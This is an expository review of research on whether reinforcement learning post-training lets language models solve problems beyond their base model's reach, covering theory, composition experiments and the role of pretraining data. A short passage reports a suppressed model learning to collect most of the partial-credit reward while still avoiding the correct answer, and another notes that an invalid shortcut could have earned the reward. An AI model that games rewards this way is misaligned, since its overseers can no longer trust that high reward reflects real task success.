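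The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true source and that training finds the best fit. Plain stochastic gradient descent can leave coverage that gets worse with length, although normalising the size of its steps fixes this. On Chen and colleagues' graph task, coverage got worse late in training because nine in ten graphs in the data followed one rule and the rest followed the opposite rule. The model could not tell which graphs followed which rule, so further training improved its average fit by favouring the common rule, which made correct paths for the other graphs rarer. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was therefore a worse starting point for repeated sampling than one from the middle of the run.

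### The cost of a rare success

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse policy gradient, the family of RL methods that includes GRPO, in a simplified setting. An answer has L steps, each step offers k choices, and exactly one complete answer is correct. The network's features are fixed, and training changes only its final linear layer. The analysis also assumes a margin condition, meaning that some setting of that layer scores the correct next step at least γ above every alternative whenever all earlier steps are correct.

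Let α be the probability that the base model gives to the correct answer at the start. Up to logarithmic factors, a version of policy gradient then needs about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries to bring the expected error down to ε. At α = 1/1,024 and a target error of 1%, the sum in brackets is about 1,100. A margin of 0.1 multiplies that by 100.

In the version analysed, a failed attempt leaves the model unchanged, and a successful attempt causes the same update as supervised training on that answer. A linear learner with margin γ makes about 1/γ² mistakes before it has learned the task, and after each mistake the algorithm needs about 1/α draws to find the correct answer. Multiplying these two numbers gives the first term of the formula.

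Problems in real collections vary widely in difficulty, so Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile. If all problems are ranked from lowest to highest by the base model's chance of solving them, the likelihood quantile at ε is the chance at the point where a share ε of the problems lies below. Suppose that, in a collection of 100 problems, the base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 90 problems, a 1 in 1,024 chance for each of seven, and a 1 in 10^20 chance for each of the other three. The likelihood quantile at 5% is then 1/1,024, so a final error of 5% is feasible. At 2% the quantile is 1/10^20, so a final error of 2% is not feasible.

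The quantile allows a training run to leave a few hopeless problems unsolved, but an optimal policy must solve them all. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the lowest coverage coefficient of an optimal policy equals the average, over all problems, of one divided by the base model's chance of a correct answer. In the example, the three hardest problems raise this average to about 3 × 10^18, and the other 97 hardly affect it.

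Without help from the base model, the search is blind guessing among k^L answers. With 10 choices at each of 20 steps, that takes 10^20 guesses on average, or about three million years at a million guesses per second. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that every algorithm limited to outcome rewards needs on the order of k^L guesses on at least some tasks. Better pretraining doesn't remove the difficulty in their setting. A base model trained on n labelled examples already has an error of about 1/(nγ²), and in the worst case, reducing it much further through RL takes about k^L queries. They also prove that no other pretraining method can guarantee a better likelihood quantile from so few examples.

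On such tasks, RL either has nothing left to improve or would need too many attempts to improve it. Real training looks different from this worst case. The base model that Yue and colleagues trained could already solve nearly all of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so almost every problem it failed the first time was solvable in a practical number of attempts. The worst case has no such problems, because the base model solves the ones that matter no more often than blind guessing would.

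Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared the likelihood quantiles of Qwen3-8B and its base model on MATH500. The trained model's quantile was higher over most of the range, but below a certain share of problems both were zero, which they take as a sign that training had not extended the model's support. The test is too coarse to show this, because they drew only 64 answers per problem, and a model that fails all 64 times could still have a success rate above 4%. Two models may also fail on the same share of problems without failing on the same ones.

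### Checking every step

The number of queries no longer has to grow exponentially with the number of steps if a checker reports, after each step, whether the answer is correct so far. An algorithm can then keep trying choices for the first step until one passes, and do the same for each later step. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that about (L × k + 1/ε)/γ² queries are enough, so L × k replaces k^L. With 10 choices and 20 steps, L × k is 200. Their algorithm allows up to about 80 tries per step to be reasonably sure of getting through all 20, but most steps need far fewer.

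A base model that is better than random further reduces the number of tries needed, and now only its accuracy on single steps matters. The table gives the average number of tries needed to sample one correct 20-step answer from the model, before any factors for accuracy or margin.

| The model at each step | Complete answers, if only the result is checked | Single steps, if each step is checked |
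|---|---|---|
| Guesses blindly among ten choices | 10^20 | 200 |
| Right half the time | about 1 million | 40 |
| Right 90% of the time | 8 | 22 |
| Always right at 19 steps, right once in 1,024 tries at the other | 1,024 | 1,043 |

The last row shows that checking each step does little for a solution that depends on one rare action. The model no longer has to rewrite the other nineteen steps on every attempt, but it still has to produce the rare action. Occasional random guessing would soon find that action among ten choices, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, guessing is worse than sampling from the model. Process rewards remove the difficulty that comes from length, so they help most with long chains of fairly familiar steps.

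Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu ran a synthetic test in which each answer had 128 steps, with 32 choices at each step. After pretraining, the model gave the correct answer a probability below 10^-12 on four of 32 groups of inputs. RL with outcome rewards made no progress on any of the four in 4,000 updates of 1,024 attempts each. With process rewards, the average probability of a correct answer on those groups rose. Process rewards gave credit for a correct opening even when the rest of the answer was wrong, so the algorithm didn't have to retry individual steps.

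This does get past the base model's limit, but much of the new information comes from the checker. Someone without a model could work out the 20-step answer by asking the same checker at most 200 questions. Such checkers rarely exist for problems nobody has solved. A proof checker, for example, can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads towards the theorem.

Foster and colleagues obtain a similar saving while scoring only complete answers. They define coverage step by step, as the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any single next action. If this factor is 2 at every step, the factor for a whole answer of L steps can be 2^L, or about a million for 20 steps. Their algorithm returns to partial answers and explores from there, and its running time depends on the per-step factor. They assume that a linear function of the features describes the best policy's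 choices after every partial answer, including wrong ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume such structure only after correct partial answers, which is one reason why their exponential lower bound does not contradict this result.

### Raising and lowering the starting probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the starting probability directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They used supervised fine-tuning to make one behaviour more likely or to suppress it, then ran RL. In the simpler experiment, the behaviour was writing a particular film quote word for word, and the reward depended on whether the whole quote appeared. The table shows how often each model produced the quote in 10,000 samples, before and after RL.

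| Model | Made more likely first | Unmodified | Suppressed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

The results follow the order the theory predicts. Models that initially produced the quote in at least 3.5% of samples learned it almost perfectly, those that started below 0.5% learned it poorly, and those that never produced it in 10,000 samples didn't learn it at all. The largest model was among the failures, so size did not make up for a missing behaviour. The unmodified Qwen2-7B took about 40 updates before its reward began to rise, which is consistent with learning that can't begin until the model has its first successes.

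The other experiment used a 2025 AIME problem that asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0 (the answer is 117). Here Clay and colleagues also tried a denser reward, in which a second language model checked each solution for five milestones and gave more credit for the later ones. They measured success over 128 attempts with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| | Made more likely first | Unmodified | Suppressed first |
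|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| After RL with outcome reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| After RL with partial credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0.0% |

The unmodified model solved the problem nearly every time when trained with partial credit, but stalled at about 10% without it. Some of its new solutions combined partial steps differently from the worked solution used for fine-tuning. Starting probability alone cannot explain the stall, though, since Qwen2-7B began at a similar 3.5% on the film quote and reached 99.9% with only the outcome reward.

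In the film-quote task, the denser reward measured how many single-character edits separated the output from the target. With this reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the outcome reward, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0%, compared with 0.71%.

Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviours with vanishing support in the base model, but their results show only that dense rewards make learning from rare successes much more reliable. The two clear successes started at 3.9% and 0.48%, which is rare but frequent enough for sampling to find. At 3.9%, about 27% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a correct answer. The unmodified Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quote in 10,000 samples, stayed at zero even with the dense reward.

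The suppressed AIME model never solved its problem, but under partial credit its average reward climbed to about 0.6, the most a solution could earn without giving the answer 117. It had apparently learned to collect nearly all of that credit while still avoiding 117, as its earlier training had taught it to. A dense reward can therefore lead a model to the last step of a solution and still fail to teach it that step, if the model rarely produces it.

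### What the assumptions leave open

The exponential bounds assume that reward comes only at the end. With partial credit or step-level checks, this assumption no longer holds, and the difficulty of learning depends on the hardest single step. But someone has to supply the extra information. Clay and colleagues could supply the AIME milestones only because they knew how to solve the problem.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also assume one correct answer per problem. Real problems usually have many correct solutions, and the chance of solving a problem depends on their total probability. If a problem has 1,000 different solutions and the base model writes each with a probability of one in a million, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* counts all correct answers together in its coverage cost. Chen and colleagues suggest a weaker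 kind of coverage for reasoning tasks, which requires only that the model reach the right final answer by some route. A problem can therefore lie inside the effective support even if a particular solution path lies far outside it.

The proofs also assume a linear model on fixed features. In a real network, RL can change the features as well as the final layer, so training might lead the network to represent a hard problem in the same way as an easier one it has already learned, which could let a solution method carry over. The lower bounds still apply when the features can change, because the richer class of models includes the hard cases. Changing the features helps only if training produces ones that suit the task. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning large models behaves roughly as if the features were fixed, and they regard efficient exploration with general networks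 as perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

The worst-case assumption matters most for the dispute about RL. A worst-case lower bound proves that some tasks are hard, and the theorist can choose tasks for which practice on other problems is useless. Foster and colleagues' construction has a single prompt, so there is no other problem to learn from. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu allow many problems, but the amount of training required can be exponential only if solving the easy ones helps little with the hard ones. In mathematics and programming, many steps recur from one problem to the next, so practice on easier problems may make a hard one feasible to learn. Theorems about curricula, which order problems from short to long, rely on this kind of transfer.

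## The case that reinforcement learning builds new solutions from known steps

People who hold this view agree that RL can reinforce only what the model samples, but they think training can help with a problem before the model has sampled a complete solution to it. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, practice on solvable problems may improve the steps that harder ones need, until the model produces complete solutions that never appeared in its training rollouts. The evidence comes mostly from artificial tasks, because researchers can control which steps a model has already learned only in those tasks.

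### Small gains on every step

In the earlier example of a ten-step solution, the base model gets each step right half the time, so it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. If practice on other problems makes each step 90% reliable, the model succeeds in 35% of attempts. Making each step 1.8 times as reliable therefore makes the whole solution 357 times as likely.

This factor grows with the length of the solution. Pure sharpening with a fixed weight w instead multiplies the odds of success by w on every problem, regardless of the solution's length. In the table, w is 548, which makes the two mechanisms give the same result on the ten-step problem.

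| Steps in the solution | Base model, each step 50% reliable | Each step 90% reliable | Pure sharpening, w = 548 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 12% | 0.05% |

Sharpening does better on the short problem but leaves the long one nearly unsolved. Large gains on problems much longer than those in training are therefore a sign that the steps themselves have improved.

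In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the collapse of success rates over long chains of steps the "multiplicative barrier". In their example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem in only 0.24% of attempts, and would most likely fail 128 times in a row. At 70% per step, it solves the problem in 17% of attempts.

The experiments tested this with four invented notations for algebraic systems. In one, each state is three letters, and two states are combined by adding them letter by letter, with A as 0 and Z as 25, wrapping around after Z, so A,C,Z and B,B,C give B,D,B. Another hides ordinary whole numbers behind a cipher. Of the other two, one follows the moves of a Rubik's cube and the other a set of reversible knitting instructions. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were trained with RL for 100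 steps on problems with a single operation, then tested on problems with two to five operations.

Wang and colleagues then tested the trained models on problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts. The trained models solved 22.6% of these at least once in eight attempts, and their average success rate on the ones they solved was about 60%. A base model that fails a problem 128 times could still have a 2.3% chance of solving it, so some of these problems may have been solvable on rare occasions before training. But no training problem had more than one operation, so RL cannot have reinforced a rare correct solution to any of these test problems, and the gains had to come from practice on other problems.

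More reliable steps may not explain all of the gain. The models' average reward on single operations started near zero, so part of what they learned may have been the conventions of the task or how to present an answer, which would help on problems of every length. Wang and colleagues also measured the accuracy of each step separately, multiplied the results and compared the product with accuracy on the whole problem, finding correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. This fits the theory, but a correlation would also appear if some of the four systems were harder than others for both single steps and whole problems.

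The experiment also suggests why a model could gain the ability to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others in the same RL run. The Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had done well before, while the Qwen models mostly did not. If a step becomes less reliable, every problem that uses it becomes harder, especially long problems that use it repeatedly.

On this account, RL only sharpens individual steps, but this makes new whole solutions possible and can take a model well beyond its base model's effective support.

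### Learning to join functions

The ability to perform individual steps reliably may be of little use to a model that does not combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two abilities in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by first teaching a model the steps and then rewarding it for combining them.

The steps are 25 functions that transform a string of letters. For example, one removes repeated neighbouring letters and another removes vowels. Applying them in that order turns "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "ths". The functions have meaningless names such as func_16, so the model cannot infer from the names what they do.

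In the first stage, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definition of a function and had it work out the result on various strings. They kept the correct answers, about 116,000 examples, and trained the model on them with the definitions deleted from the prompts, so it had to memorise what each function does. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts is called rejection fine-tuning.

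In the second stage, the model was given only the functions' names. The researchers split the functions into two groups, one for training and one for building the test problems. They trained one model with RL on single functions and another with RL on pairs, such as func_16 applied to the result of func_15. They also trained a third model on pairs, but with repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning.

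| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two nested functions | Accuracy on three |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never practised on more than two. The test functions did not appear during RL, so the model could not have memorised useful pairs and must have learned something about nesting that applied to functions it knew only from the first stage.

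The result for single functions counts against the simplest version of the multiplicative account. That model was about 90% accurate on one function, so if only its accuracy on each step mattered, it should have solved about 73% of the problems with three, but it solved almost none. Yuan and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the answers to three-function problems by type of error. Without RL on pairs, the models ignored the nesting altogether in more than half of their answers, usually evaluating one function and then stopping. After RL on pairs, this error disappeared. The model got 28% of the problems right, and in another 55% it followed the nesting correctly but made a mistake in one of the functions.

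As the number of attempts per problem grew, the model trained with RL on both single functions and pairs lost some of its lead over the first-stage model on problems with one or two functions, much as Yue and colleagues found on mathematics benchmarks. On problems with five functions, its lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed such gains because they trained and tested on problems the base model could already solve given many attempts, so RL gave the model little incentive to learn anything new. This criticism is fair for MATH500, where Yue and colleagues' base model left RL little room to improve.

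The better evidence that the model has a new skill is that it improved at depths, and on functions, that RL never rewarded. A widening lead is not enough by itself, because when successes are rare, pure sharpening also produces a lead that widens over the first several hundred attempts.

It is less clear whether the skill was new. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pretraining data surely included nested functions. The first stage then trained the model on 116,000 solutions that each applied a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one. RL on pairs of functions could have removed this habit and restored an ability the model already had. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) makes a related objection, that it is hard to tell whether a pretrained model has learned to compose or RL has amplified compositional patterns from pretraining.

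What RL taught also helped on another task, Countdown, in which the player combines a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. Yuan and colleagues used rejection fine-tuning to teach models the basic form of this task, with two numbers, and then gave some of them RL on string functions only. On puzzles with three numbers, accuracy was about 17% without RL, 20% after RL on single string functions and 35% after RL that included pairs of them. A model that had learned to nest string functions but had no training on Countdown failed completely.

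The contrast between RL and rejection fine-tuning is the most practically important result here, because both methods used the same kind of problem and learned from the model's own attempts. Yuan and colleagues do not explain the contrast in detail, but the rewrite-grammar experiments below suggest a reason. RL does not always teach composition either. *Select and Improve* (2026), *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) and *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) all describe models that knew the single steps but did not learn to combine them through RL.

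### Solutions of a shape that training left out

Nesting more functions makes a solution longer but doesn't change its shape, since the model still applies one function after another. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated length from shape. They replaced the numbers in a Countdown solution with letters, so that 9/3 + 1 has the shape A/B + C, and counted expressions that differ only in the order of a sum or product as one shape. This gives 18 shapes with three numbers and 96 with four.

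Ordinary Countdown datasets contain mostly addition and subtraction, because multiplying or dividing random numbers rarely gives a whole number in the permitted range. The researchers therefore chose each shape first and then looked for numbers to fit it. This gave them 4,000 training puzzles for most shapes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three and four numbers.

The models also got better at longer puzzles. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) went from 2% to 68% on puzzles with five numbers and from 1% to 41% on those with six. The base models' few successes looked like guesswork, since their accuracy on the smaller puzzles was close to that of trying random expressions.

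For the test of form, Park and colleagues removed A/B + C from the training puzzles, along with 14 four-number shapes that contain it or reduce to it when part of the expression is evaluated. They then gave the base model and the trained model 1,024 attempts each at every test puzzle. Each shape had ten test puzzles, so each percentage below is the share of 10,240 attempts that correctly solved the puzzle using that shape.

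| Shape absent from training | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 1.2% | 55% |
| A/B + C/D | 0.2% | 70% |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 | 6.0% |
| A/(B/C + D) | 0 | 4.3% |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 0.2% |

The base model could write most of these shapes, but it rarely used them where they worked. It wrote A/B + C 1,335 times across the whole test set, but only 127 were correct answers to puzzles built on that shape. RL seems mainly to have taught the model when a shape applies. In the third and fourth rows, the base model never succeeded in 10,240 attempts, so its average success rate with those shapes was almost certainly below 0.03%. The trained model's rates were more than a hundred times higher.

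The design has one gap, because some puzzles have solutions of more than one shape. For example, 4, 2 and 2 make 4 either as 4/2 + 2 or as 4 + 2 − 2. RL may therefore have rewarded a shape even if no training puzzles were built from it. Such cases are probably too rare to account for the largest gains, but they make "never trained" slightly too strong.

Shapes also differed in how easily RL taught them. Balanced shapes, which join two pairs of numbers, were easiest, followed by left-heavy shapes, where the complicated part comes before the last operation, and then right-heavy shapes such as A/(B − C/D). To write a right-heavy expression, the model must commit to dividing A before it has written the expression to divide by. When the last operation was a division, the smallest model's answers were correct 88% of the time with balanced shapes, 77% with left-heavy ones and 61% with right-heavy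 ones.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Park and colleagues had a model write expressions as functions, such as div(add(1, 2), 3), which meant it always had to name the operation first, the difference between left-heavy and right-heavy shapes mostly disappeared. When they trained a model on correct answers by supervised fine-tuning, it mastered the four-number shapes in the opposite order, with right-heavy ones first. The order therefore depends on learning by trial and error as well as on the puzzles. In RL, a model has to produce a right-heavy solution before it can be rewarded for it, whereas a model that imitates answers sees such solutions as often as any others.

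The same preference may exist in theorem proving. Park and colleagues examined proofs in the formal language Lean that begin by splitting a statement into two parts. In the fine-tuning data of a 32-billion-parameter prover, 35% of these proofs had most of their steps in the second part. After RL, the share was 29% in the prover's own proofs of statements from that data. The model from just before RL was not available for comparison, so the drop may have other causes.

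When training contained only easy three-number puzzles, or left out right-heavy shapes based on subtraction and division, all three runs of the smallest model got stuck earning a small reward for correct formatting. When training included a random half of all shapes, all three runs succeeded, and the model went on to produce more than 95% of the shapes. Variety in the training problems apparently mattered more than practice on every shape.

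Park and colleagues take no side on whether RL sharpens or discovers, and regard their results as compatible with both. The results are hard to explain with a model that treats each problem separately, but RL could produce them by sharpening the choice of operation at each point.

### Shortcuts that pretraining never contained

In all these experiments, RL could succeed by making better use of steps the model already had. Abdulsalam and colleagues designed a task for which that would not be enough. They also pretrained the model themselves, so they knew exactly what its training data contained.

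Their task uses a rewrite grammar, a set of rules for replacing letters with strings. The alphabet has 20 letters, and each can expand into one to three different strings. Three of the rules are

a → qs, q → nd, s → iq.

Expanding a letter replaces it with one of its strings, and contracting does the reverse. For example, the letter a can expand to qs, then nds, then ndiq. The problem is to get from ndiq back to a, which takes three contractions: ndiq → qiq → qs → a.

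The researchers pretrained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of such moves. Each line in the data made exactly one valid expansion or contraction, and the chains had no target. The researchers then trained the model with RL, giving it a string and a target letter. The reward was 1 if each line the model wrote followed from the one before and the last line reached the target, and 0 otherwise.

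A solution also had to fit in 256 tokens. On the easiest of five levels, the model could reach the target within this limit by contracting one string at a time. On the other four, even an error-free solution written that way would be too long, so the model had to do several contractions in one line. Abdulsalam and colleagues distinguish macros, which merge steps that build on one another (qiq → a, skipping qs), from parallel contractions, which carry out independent steps together (ndiq → qs).

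The pretrained model solved none of the problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After GRPO, it solved problems on those levels within 16 attempts.

Here, "unsolvable" means unsolvable within the token limit. The base model already knew every rule the problems required, so it might well have solved many of them if it had been allowed to write longer answers. The experiment shows that RL produced compressed steps that were absent from pretraining, and that the model needed them to solve these problems within the limit. It does not show that RL let the model reach targets that were out of reach at any answer length. RL still did more than make known steps reliable, which could not have helped on the harder levels.

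The shortcuts (valid macros and parallel contractions) became common only after RL had made single contractions more reliable. The model then reused the ones that worked until it had a stable set. They probably began as lapses, since a network that gives every token some probability will sometimes skip a line. Exploration was narrow, however, because the sampler chose only among the five most likely tokens at each position during training. The model could therefore try a shortcut only if every token in it ranked in the top five at its position.

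### Why imitation of successes falls behind

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model by rejection fine-tuning, with the same problems and the same number of rollouts per problem. It improved early and then levelled off. The model tried many shortcuts, but many were invalid because they replaced a string with something the rules do not allow. The reward did not rule these out because the checker looked only at the format and the final letter.

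The difference lies in what each method does with failures. Suppose n of the G rollouts on a problem succeed, and some pattern, such as an invalid shortcut, appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the GRPO advantages of all the rollouts that contain the pattern gives

√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

The sign depends only on the second bracket. GRPO makes a pattern more likely if it is more common among the successes than among the failures, and less likely if the reverse is true. (The calculation leaves out the limits on update size and the penalty for drifting from the base model.)

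If two of eight rollouts succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. For an invalid shortcut that appears in one success and five failures, these advantages sum to about −1.2, so GRPO suppresses it. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains only on the two successes, so it teaches the model to copy the shortcut.

With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction, which helps explain why rejection fine-tuning does well at first. In practice, rejection fine-tuning trains on a few successes at a time, and each round can add accidental errors that the next round copies.

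This explains why GRPO drops invalid shortcuts that tend to accompany failure, but not why the model didn't learn to invent an invalid rule that leads straight to the target. Such a jump would earn the reward every time, and GRPO would reinforce it as soon as the model tried it. Pretraining on valid moves alone may have made such jumps so unlikely that the model never sampled them, but it would be safer to check each line when assigning the reward.

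### The same result in a pretrained language model

The letters in the grammar have no meaning, so a macro is always the same string, and the model might have memorised a list of macros. To test whether RL can teach a shortcut as a general operation, Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as "and", "or" and "exclusive or" (⊕, true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). The model had to simplify a circuit step by step.

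Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model what each gate does, using made-up gate names, and how to remove one gate at a time. RL followed, with a limit of 128 tokens. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of the 40 test circuits that fit within the limit when simplified one gate at a time, but rarely solved the others, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts, the model solved 27 of 40 circuits that required saving one line, 20 that required saving two, 6 that required saving three and 4 that required saving four. The researchers checked every line of these solutions and found no invalid step.

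Each circuit used new variable names, so the model could not succeed by repeating a memorised string. The table shows how often the model correctly applied four shortcuts where they were available. The fine-tuning examples contained none of these shortcuts. X and Y can stand for any part of a circuit.

| Shortcut | Needed during RL | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
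| X and (Y ⊕ not Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model extended what it had learned to the third shortcut, which RL never required. Like the first two, this shortcut relies on part of the circuit being always true or always false. The model never used the fourth, which depends on a different idea, so its learning transferred only to a shortcut similar to the ones it had practised.

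Qwen3-4B has seen Boolean algebra in pretraining and may have recognised "exclusive or" behind the made-up name, so Abdulsalam and colleagues' objection to Yuan and colleagues applies here too. But Qwen never used the fourth shortcut, a standard textbook law that a model simply recalling Boolean algebra might be expected to use at least once. Still, the small grammar model is clearer evidence that the shortcuts were new, while the Qwen experiment is better evidence that RL can teach them in a general form.

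### What pretraining had to supply

RL did not produce shortcuts from every pretrained model. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied the pretraining data through a number ρ, which multiplies the weight of contractions. If a string allows three expansions and one contraction, with equal weights before ρ is applied, the next move is a contraction with probability 1/4 at ρ = 1 and 4/7 at ρ = 4, the setting in the main experiment. A higher ρ puts more contractions into the data and makes consecutive contractions more likely.

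At low ρ, RL never reliably produced macros or parallel contractions, even though valid contractions were present throughout pretraining. At higher ρ, shortcuts appeared earlier and in larger numbers.

The researchers built another pretraining dataset to test whether the number of contractions or their arrangement made the difference. It contained contractions about as often as the ρ = 2 data, but fewer of them were consecutive. The model trained on it behaved much like the ρ = 1 model. RL could build shortcuts only where the model had already seen consecutive contractions, not just single ones.

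## The case that pretraining data decide the outcome

In the rewrite-grammar experiments of Abdulsalam and colleagues, the same RL procedure produced shortcuts when it started from some pretrained models but not others. People who hold the third view think this dependence on the pretrained model explains most of the dispute, because the first two camps have studied models with different pretraining. They think RL looks like sharpening when pretraining already covered the test problems, looks like discovery when pretraining supplied the steps but not the longer solutions, and fails when pretraining left out the steps too.

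Developers rarely disclose the pretraining data of published models, so most of the evidence comes from small models that researchers pretrained themselves.

### Problems just beyond the pretraining range

The most direct test comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated arithmetic word problems from dependency graphs, which record which quantities are needed to compute each of the others. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and the same graph can be turned into a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival.

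The researchers pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems and worked solutions with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts per problem, this base model solved nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then ran GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

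No run raised pass@128 on problems within the pretraining range, although pass@1 rose. On longer problems, RL on 11–14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The reward climbed during the runs on 9–12 and 11–14 operations but hardly moved in the other two, probably because few groups of attempts in those runs contained both successes and failures. Zhang and colleagues say RL is productive at the model's "edge of competence", meaning on problems that it usually fails but sometimes solves when given many attempts.

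The RL run on problems with 11–14 operations also improved pass@128 on problems with 15–20. RL training included no problems that long, so it cannot have reinforced rare solutions to them. The lack of improvement within the pretraining range is much weaker evidence about RL, because the base model left almost no room for improvement there.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two camps. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers well, while Yuan and colleagues tested invented functions. On MATH500, Yue and colleagues' base model left RL little room to improve, so saturation explains that result. But it doesn't explain why coverage fell on their training problems, many of which were at the edge of competence. Pretraining may have covered similar problems heavily, but only the developer can check, and the base model's first-attempt score of under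 10% hardly suggests it.

### Checking the steps as well as the answers

If a model reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning in 2% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 128 attempts. Grading only the final answers could therefore make a model appear to solve problems it cannot reason through, and hide any real gain from RL.

Zhang and colleagues used a program to turn each written solution back into a dependency graph. An attempt counts as correct only if its final answer is right and it includes every quantity in the reference solution, with the right value and computed from the right inputs. Extra steps are allowed. The check might reject a valid solution that takes another route, but the risk is small because the model has only seen solutions in one style.

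They also tried the check as a process reward. Combining it with the outcome reward raised pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4–5% over the outcome reward alone. This process reward is easy to compute here because each generated problem comes with its graph, but it would be hard to compute in almost any other setting.

### How much exposure a new context needs

Another set of experiments tested whether RL could transfer reasoning to an unfamiliar kind of story. During pretraining, the model saw problems of up to 20 operations in a common kind of story, and few or no problems in a rare kind. In most versions, the problems in the rare kind had only two operations, so the model could learn the vocabulary and basic steps but not how to build long solutions there.

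| Rare context in pretraining | Rare context in RL data | Result in the rare context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No transfer |
| 0.1%, two operations only | 50% | No transfer |
| 1%, two operations only | 50% | Transfer, even at 20 operations |
| 1%, two operations only | 0–1% | Little transfer |
| 1%, two operations only | 10% | pass@128 up by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, 2 to 20 operations | None | Substantial transfer |

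The claim that RL needs about 1% exposure rests on the first three rows. They are good evidence that simple examples can be enough, since the model learned to solve 20-operation problems in a context where it had seen only two-operation problems in pretraining. But the last row shows that 1% is not a general threshold. A tenth as much exposure was enough when it included long problems, even though RL included no problems from the rare context.

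One percent is also less sparse than it sounds, since it is roughly 100 million of the 10 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues used the same amount of RL at each exposure level. A longer run might have succeeded at 0.1%, where successes may have been rare rather than absent.

A related experiment varied the share of the hardest problems within the pretraining range. Raising this share improved the model both before and after RL, but RL added the most at intermediate shares. At 20%, RL raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. The model with the best results after RL may therefore be one that RL improved relatively little.

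### Mid-training at equal compute

Mid-training continues next-token prediction on narrower data before RL begins. Zhang and colleagues used it to train on worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations, and compared it with RL on the same problems using the same amount of compute.

For a model with P parameters, training on one token of text takes about 6P calculations. One token of a rollout takes about 10P: 2P to generate it, 2P to run the reference model for the penalty on drift, and 6P for the update. With six rollouts per problem, each counted as 2,048 tokens, one RL problem takes as much compute as mid-training on 20,480 tokens. This estimate probably overstates the compute for RL somewhat, because 2,048 tokens is the maximum rollout length.

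On problems with 11 to 14 operations, spending 80% of the budget on mid-training and 20% on RL gave the best pass@1. On longer problems, which neither stage had included, spending most of the budget on RL worked better. Combining mid-training with RL still beat RL alone by 10.8% on these longer problems.

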